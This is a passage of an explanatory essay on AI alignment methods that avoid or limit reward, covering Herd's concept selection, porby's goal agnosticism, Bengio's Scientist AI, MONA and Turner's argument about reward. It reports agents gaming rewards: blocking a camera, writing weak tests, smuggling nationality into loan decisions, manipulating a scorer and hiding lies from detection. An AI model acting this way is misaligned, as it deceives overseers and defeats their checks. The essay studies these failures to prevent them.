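Under this limit, an agent can do better than people by choosing better moments to act. Suppose 20 of every 100 deliveries run into heavy traffic and arrive late unless the driver speeds. Human drivers speed on 10 deliveries without regard to traffic, so on average they speed on only 2 of the 20, and 18 deliveries arrive late. An agent that also speeds on 10 deliveries, but only in heavy traffic, is late 10 times.

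The same example shows a weakness, because the limit controls how often the agent speeds but not where. If the records don't mention schools, the agent can do all its speeding near schools and still match the human total. The researchers also have to decide whose driving to record and which outcomes to improve, so they still specify the goal.

Byrnes raised three practical objections. Many important human actions are invisible, such as deciding what to think about. Visible ones are hard to interpret, because a recording may not show whether someone moved on purpose or was jostled. And the outcomes people most want from advanced AI, such as a new invention, have never happened, so they don't appear in any records. Beck presented no experiment, and he acknowledged that some combinations of actions and outcomes may be impossible. His proposal seems best suited to routine decisions with good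 records, where the objections about invisible actions and new inventions matter less.

### Choosing a concept the system already has

In *Goals selected from learned knowledge*, Seth Herd proposes letting a system learn about the world by any effective method, then picking its goal from the concepts it has formed. He compares this to teaching an alien what "kindness" means. A teacher could show it many kind acts, but the alien might think they were examples of charity. A teacher who could read the alien's mind could wait until it thought of kindness and say "that!"

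Herd gives three examples of plans that work this way:

- In a plan from Byrnes for agents with a critic, researchers get the agent to think about a concept and find the activity that represents it. They then change the critic so that it gives high value to plans involving that concept.
- John Wentworth's plan is for networks that have developed an internal search for ways to reach a goal. Researchers would find the part that specifies the goal and point it at another concept.
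- For an agent built on a language model, people would state the goal in ordinary words that the model already understands.

The main attraction of training goals without reward is that a system gets far more information from learning to predict than from a reward. A reward is a single number, while data can correct a prediction in many details. A concept learned from all that detail may apply better to new situations than one inferred from rewarded examples.

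People supply the evaluation when they choose the concept and attach value to it. Herd acknowledges that people may choose badly, that tools for reading networks are imperfect, and that a concept's meaning may shift if the network keeps learning. The evidence so far comes from a weaker form of control, which steers a model by altering its internal activity. According to one commenter under Herd's essay, such methods usually reach about 70% accuracy on unfamiliar behaviour.

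An imperfect reading does more damage in a planner than in a chatbot, because a planner searches for the highest-scoring plan. Suppose a system scores 1,000 plans for kindness, and each score is the plan's real kindness plus a random error that varies as much as kindness does. The top-scoring plan will be about 2.3 standard deviations kinder than average, compared with about 3.2 if the system could read kindness perfectly. That loss is tolerable, but the calculation assumes that the errors follow a bell curve. If a few plans, such as extravagant flattery, score very high without being kind, a thorough search will find them.

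Herd would reduce the risk by choosing a modest goal, such as keeping a particular team able to shut the system down, and by first trying the method on weaker, isolated systems. A mistake in choosing the concept would then be easier to correct.

Another commenter objected that training on human ratings may also select goals from what a model has already learned. Herd agreed, and said that he should perhaps have called his approach "explicit goal selection". The remaining difference is that Herd wants people to choose openly which of the model's existing concepts becomes its goal, whereas after training on ratings they have to guess which one was selected.

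### Prediction without an aim

A more radical proposal is to build a system with no goal of its own. In an *FAQ* on what he calls goal agnosticism, the pseudonymous writer porby describes systems whose only preferences are about which output should follow which input. Such a system has no built-in reason to change anything in the world. His main candidates are models trained only to predict, such as a language model before its makers train it as an assistant.

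porby imagines a machine with a switch. In one position it does nothing, and in the other it tries to bring about the worst possible outcomes. The machine as a whole has no fixed aim, but it is still unsafe. A language model is like a switch with a huge number of positions, nearly all harmless, and the text people give it selects one. A model that predicts human conversation well must have learned a lot about what people mean, so a short request is often enough to select a useful position.

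The goal therefore comes from the request. A predictor with no instructions produces arbitrary text. Given a strong chess player's game record to continue, it plays to win. porby accepts that it will also continue a disaster if someone asks it to. He also concedes, in a comment under the *FAQ*, that an agent people build on such a system will almost certainly not be goal agnostic. But people gain a powerful system that doesn't pursue anything by default, so they can try instructions and correct their mistakes.

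This advantage depends on keeping the predictor's training separate from the effects of its predictions. Suppose a program forecasts whether a bank will fail this week, and everyone reads the forecast. If it predicts failure, customers panic and the bank fails 95% of the time, whereas a prediction of survival comes true 90% of the time. Training that rewards real-world accuracy will therefore favour predicting failure, and the program will learn to cause bank failures without anyone wanting it to.

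Training on a fixed set of past records removes this incentive, because no forecast can change what happened to a bank last year. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues rely on this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They propose a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that would explain data and answer questions, with estimates of its own uncertainty. Its training objective would be fixed independently of its interactions with the world. They also suggest asking it only counterfactual questions, such as whether the bank would fail if nobody saw the forecast.

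The system could help with research, including research on building more capable AI safely, or check the plans of other AI agents. But checking plans reintroduces evaluation. If the system blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of serious harm, somebody has to choose the 1% threshold and define serious harm. A mistake in either would let bad plans through or stop good ones, even if the system estimated every probability correctly.

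Language models provide some evidence for porby's view, since people already get useful work from them with instructions in plain language. But most people use models that were also trained with rewards or human ratings, so their success is not evidence that prediction alone is enough. A predictor is also easy to turn into an agent, but porby expects developers to avoid training models to maximise narrow goals, because the results are often useless, and gives about a 70% chance that roughly goal-agnostic designs can safely deliver strongly superhuman abilities. The trend seems less encouraging, since one commenter on Byrnes's *We need a field of Reward Function Design* noted that reinforcement learning plays an increasingly large role in training recent language models.

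### Rewarding one step at a time

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues keep reward but limit what it can teach. Their method, *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each action on the sum

r = rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Rewards that arrive later don't count towards the action at all. The agent can still learn to take steps that pay off later, but only if the overseer can see their value in advance.

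In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and was rewarded if the program passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. Suppose the program passes thorough tests 60% of the time and weak ones every time. Ordinary training rewards the test-writing step for the later result, so weak tests get an average reward of 1 and thorough ones 0.6. Under MONA, the reward for that step is only the overseer's approval, perhaps 0.2 for weak tests and 0.8 for thorough ones.

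Another experiment used a simple grid in which an agent pushed boxes into a hole in view of a camera. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, but the agent earned a reward for each one. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera first so that it could push in more. In a third experiment, a model that reviewed loan applications could pass on an applicant's nationality in disguised form, because a biased reward favoured decisions that used it. MONA prevented the unwanted plans in all three settings without anyone having to detect them.

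Approval is a kind of reward shaping, but its purpose is the opposite of the potential-based shaping described earlier. Potential-based shaping never changes which policy is best, so it would have preserved the plan to write feeble tests. MONA removes the incentive for that plan by design. The overseer therefore has to judge each step before seeing its results. An overseer who approved of feeble tests because they had led to a pass would again be rewarding the agent for later consequences.

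The method can still fail within a single step. For example, a model might earn approval for tests that only look thorough. Farquhar and colleagues accept this because they argue that single-step cheating is easier to deal with than a plan spread over many steps. The experiments support that argument on small problems where a suitable overseer was available, but they can't show how well an overseer would judge steps it doesn't understand.

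This approach also limits ability, because an agent can't learn a good move whose value only becomes clear ten steps later if the overseer thinks it is a mistake. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes goes further, arguing that an AI without preferences about future results would achieve little, and that a less cautious company would soon overtake the one that built it. His objection seems too strong for work that people can already judge step by step, such as much of programming, but it is a serious problem for open-ended research.

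### The case for designing better rewards

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes responds differently to the failures of reward, arguing that researchers should work on what the reward function ought to be. He argues this because he expects future AI to resemble the brain more than today's language models do, and to have goals that come from a reward function. He complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably devote a few paragraphs to choosing that function and the rest to maximising whatever reward the designer chose.

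One of his examples is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. When it receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, it becomes very good at winning. Swapping the two numbers is a tiny change to the program, but it makes AlphaZero equally good at losing.

Punishing an AI for lying is another example of why choosing the numbers is hard. The program can only punish lies that somebody or something detects, so in practice it punishes getting caught. Suppose a lie gains the agent 1, the penalty is 10, and 5% of lies are detected. The expected penalty is 0.5, which is less than the gain. Raising the penalty to 40 makes the expected penalty 2, which is more than the gain. But if the agent learns to hide its lies well enough to cut the risk to 1%, the expected penalty falls to 0.4, and the agent again gains more from lying than it expects to lose.

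Herd's approach might do better here. An agent that judges its plans by a learned concept of honesty can give a low score to a lie that nobody else would detect, because its own world model represents the statement as false. This works only if the agent has learned the concept of honesty, not of appearing honest.

Byrnes also argues that prediction alone can never produce a motive. His example is MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero that plans with a learned model. If a programmer set its reward to zero in every situation, it would produce random outputs forever. This is true of MuZero, but it shows only that a planner needs some standard for comparing results, which a goal picture or a selected concept could also provide.

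A better reason for using reward comes from Byrnes's theory of the brain, which an essay in Asterisk explains. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and starts with very little knowledge, and a steering subsystem, which is centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem and contains innate drives. Evolution could not write "be ashamed of mistakes in front of a scientist you admire" into the steering subsystem, because a newborn has no concept of a scientist. So the steering subsystem reacts to simple innate cues, and other circuits learn to predict those reactions from the concepts the person has acquired. Laughter might start as a response to tickling, which combines mild danger with safety, and later extend to jokes.

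On this account, reward is useful because it can shape goals before the learner has the concepts to express them. Herd's proposal requires those concepts to exist first. That may be workable for an engineer who can pause training and inspect the network, but it was not possible for evolution.

The evidence for the theory is suggestive. According to the Asterisk essay, a 2023 study found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where complicated innate instructions should be if Byrnes is right. But the essay adds that his proposed circuits are not fully worked out, and that the theory will matter much less for AI safety if language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence.

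Byrnes himself treats language models as an exception. He thinks they get most of their abilities by imitating human text, which lets them follow instructions sensibly but makes it hard for them to go far beyond what people already know. One reader disagreed, arguing that imitation gives a model a range of behaviours and reinforcement learning selects among them. If so, the choice of reward already matters a great deal for these models.

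Human social instincts give Byrnes some hope. In *Reward Function Design*, he calls them an apparent proof that some reward functions produce agents that are not ruthless. They do show this is possible, but people also grow up among others of similar ability, and the same drives might produce different behaviour in a machine without equals.

### Does reward become the goal?

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward strengthens whatever processes in an agent led to it, and that these processes need not be about reward. This challenges a common assumption behind much of the debate, that an agent trained on reward will want reward.

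The arithmetic of a common training method shows what he means. After each action, the program changes the settings θ of the agent's network by

Δθ = α × δ × ∇ln π(a|s)

The last term is the direction that makes the action more likely, and δ is the reward prediction error. The reward affects only the size and sign of the change. Suppose an agent reaches a coin by running right. The update makes running right more likely, whether the agent ran right to reach the coin, to get to the end of the level, or to earn a reward.

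The CoinRun agents described earlier fit Turner's argument, since agents trying to earn the reward would not have run past the coin. So do the many people who avoid addictive drugs because they expect to find them rewarding.

However, human behaviour is weak evidence about machines. Brains contain many innate circuits besides those that learn from reward, and these may keep people from caring only about reward. Turner's argument also applies less well to systems that plan. MuZero predicts the reward that each sequence of actions will bring and searches for sequences with a high total, so predicted reward is its target by design.

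Another reply is that training could favour aiming for a high score once an agent understands its training well enough to think of doing so. An agent with that aim will do at least as well in training as an equally capable agent that aims for what the designer intended, and it will do better wherever the scorer makes mistakes. Agents tried to manipulate their scorer in the Hugging Face incident, so the worry isn't only theoretical, although the incident doesn't show how they came to behave that way.

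Turner's argument therefore holds best for agents that don't model their own training. Such an agent can learn the wrong goal even from a perfect reward, and it won't necessarily pursue reward itself if the reward is flawed. Its designer still has to find out what it learned to pursue, as with an agent trained without reward.

### What remains to be specified

This suggests that leaving out reward removes one way of getting a goal wrong, but someone still has to specify the goal. Byrnes's example of swapping AlphaZero's rewards provides a simple way to check this for each method. If people have specified a goal somewhere, a change there should reverse what the agent tries to do.

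| Method | A change that should reverse the aim |
| --- | --- |
| DishBrain | Noise after hits, a regular burst after misses |
| Goal picture | A photograph of a dirty kitchen |
| Active inference | A high preferred probability for missing the ball |
| Selected concept | A negative value for kindness in the critic |
| Prediction only | A request for the worst plan instead of the best |
| MONA | Approval for the steps the overseer used to reject |

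Every method has such a place, so the second half of the claim holds up well, but the first half needs a qualification. The kitchen robot had no reward and could still cheat by holding a photograph in front of its camera. A predictor that learns only from old records can't cheat in training, because its actions don't change the records. Leaving out reward helps most when it also removes the agent's power over whatever judges it. MONA keeps reward but reduces that power by giving an early action no credit for reward that a deception brings later.

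Part of the claim is close to a matter of logic, so no experiment could overturn it. As in the three-position game, identical agents with identical input can't reliably satisfy both an experimenter who wants hits and one who wants misses. Experiments could still show that people need to specify very little, because a system that has learned enough about them will adopt their aims by default.

To test this, researchers could train several models only to predict text that nobody has filtered for good conduct. They would then have each model control a robot in simulated households, with no instruction, example, goal or score. Residents of different households would want different things, so that a fixed habit of tidying up would not be mistaken for helpfulness, and the robot could learn their wishes only by watching and listening. The claim would be in serious doubt if nearly all the models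 worked out what the residents wanted and did it, even when the researchers changed the training text and the way they connected the model to the robot. The claim would stand if the models understood the residents' wishes but acted on them only when asked.
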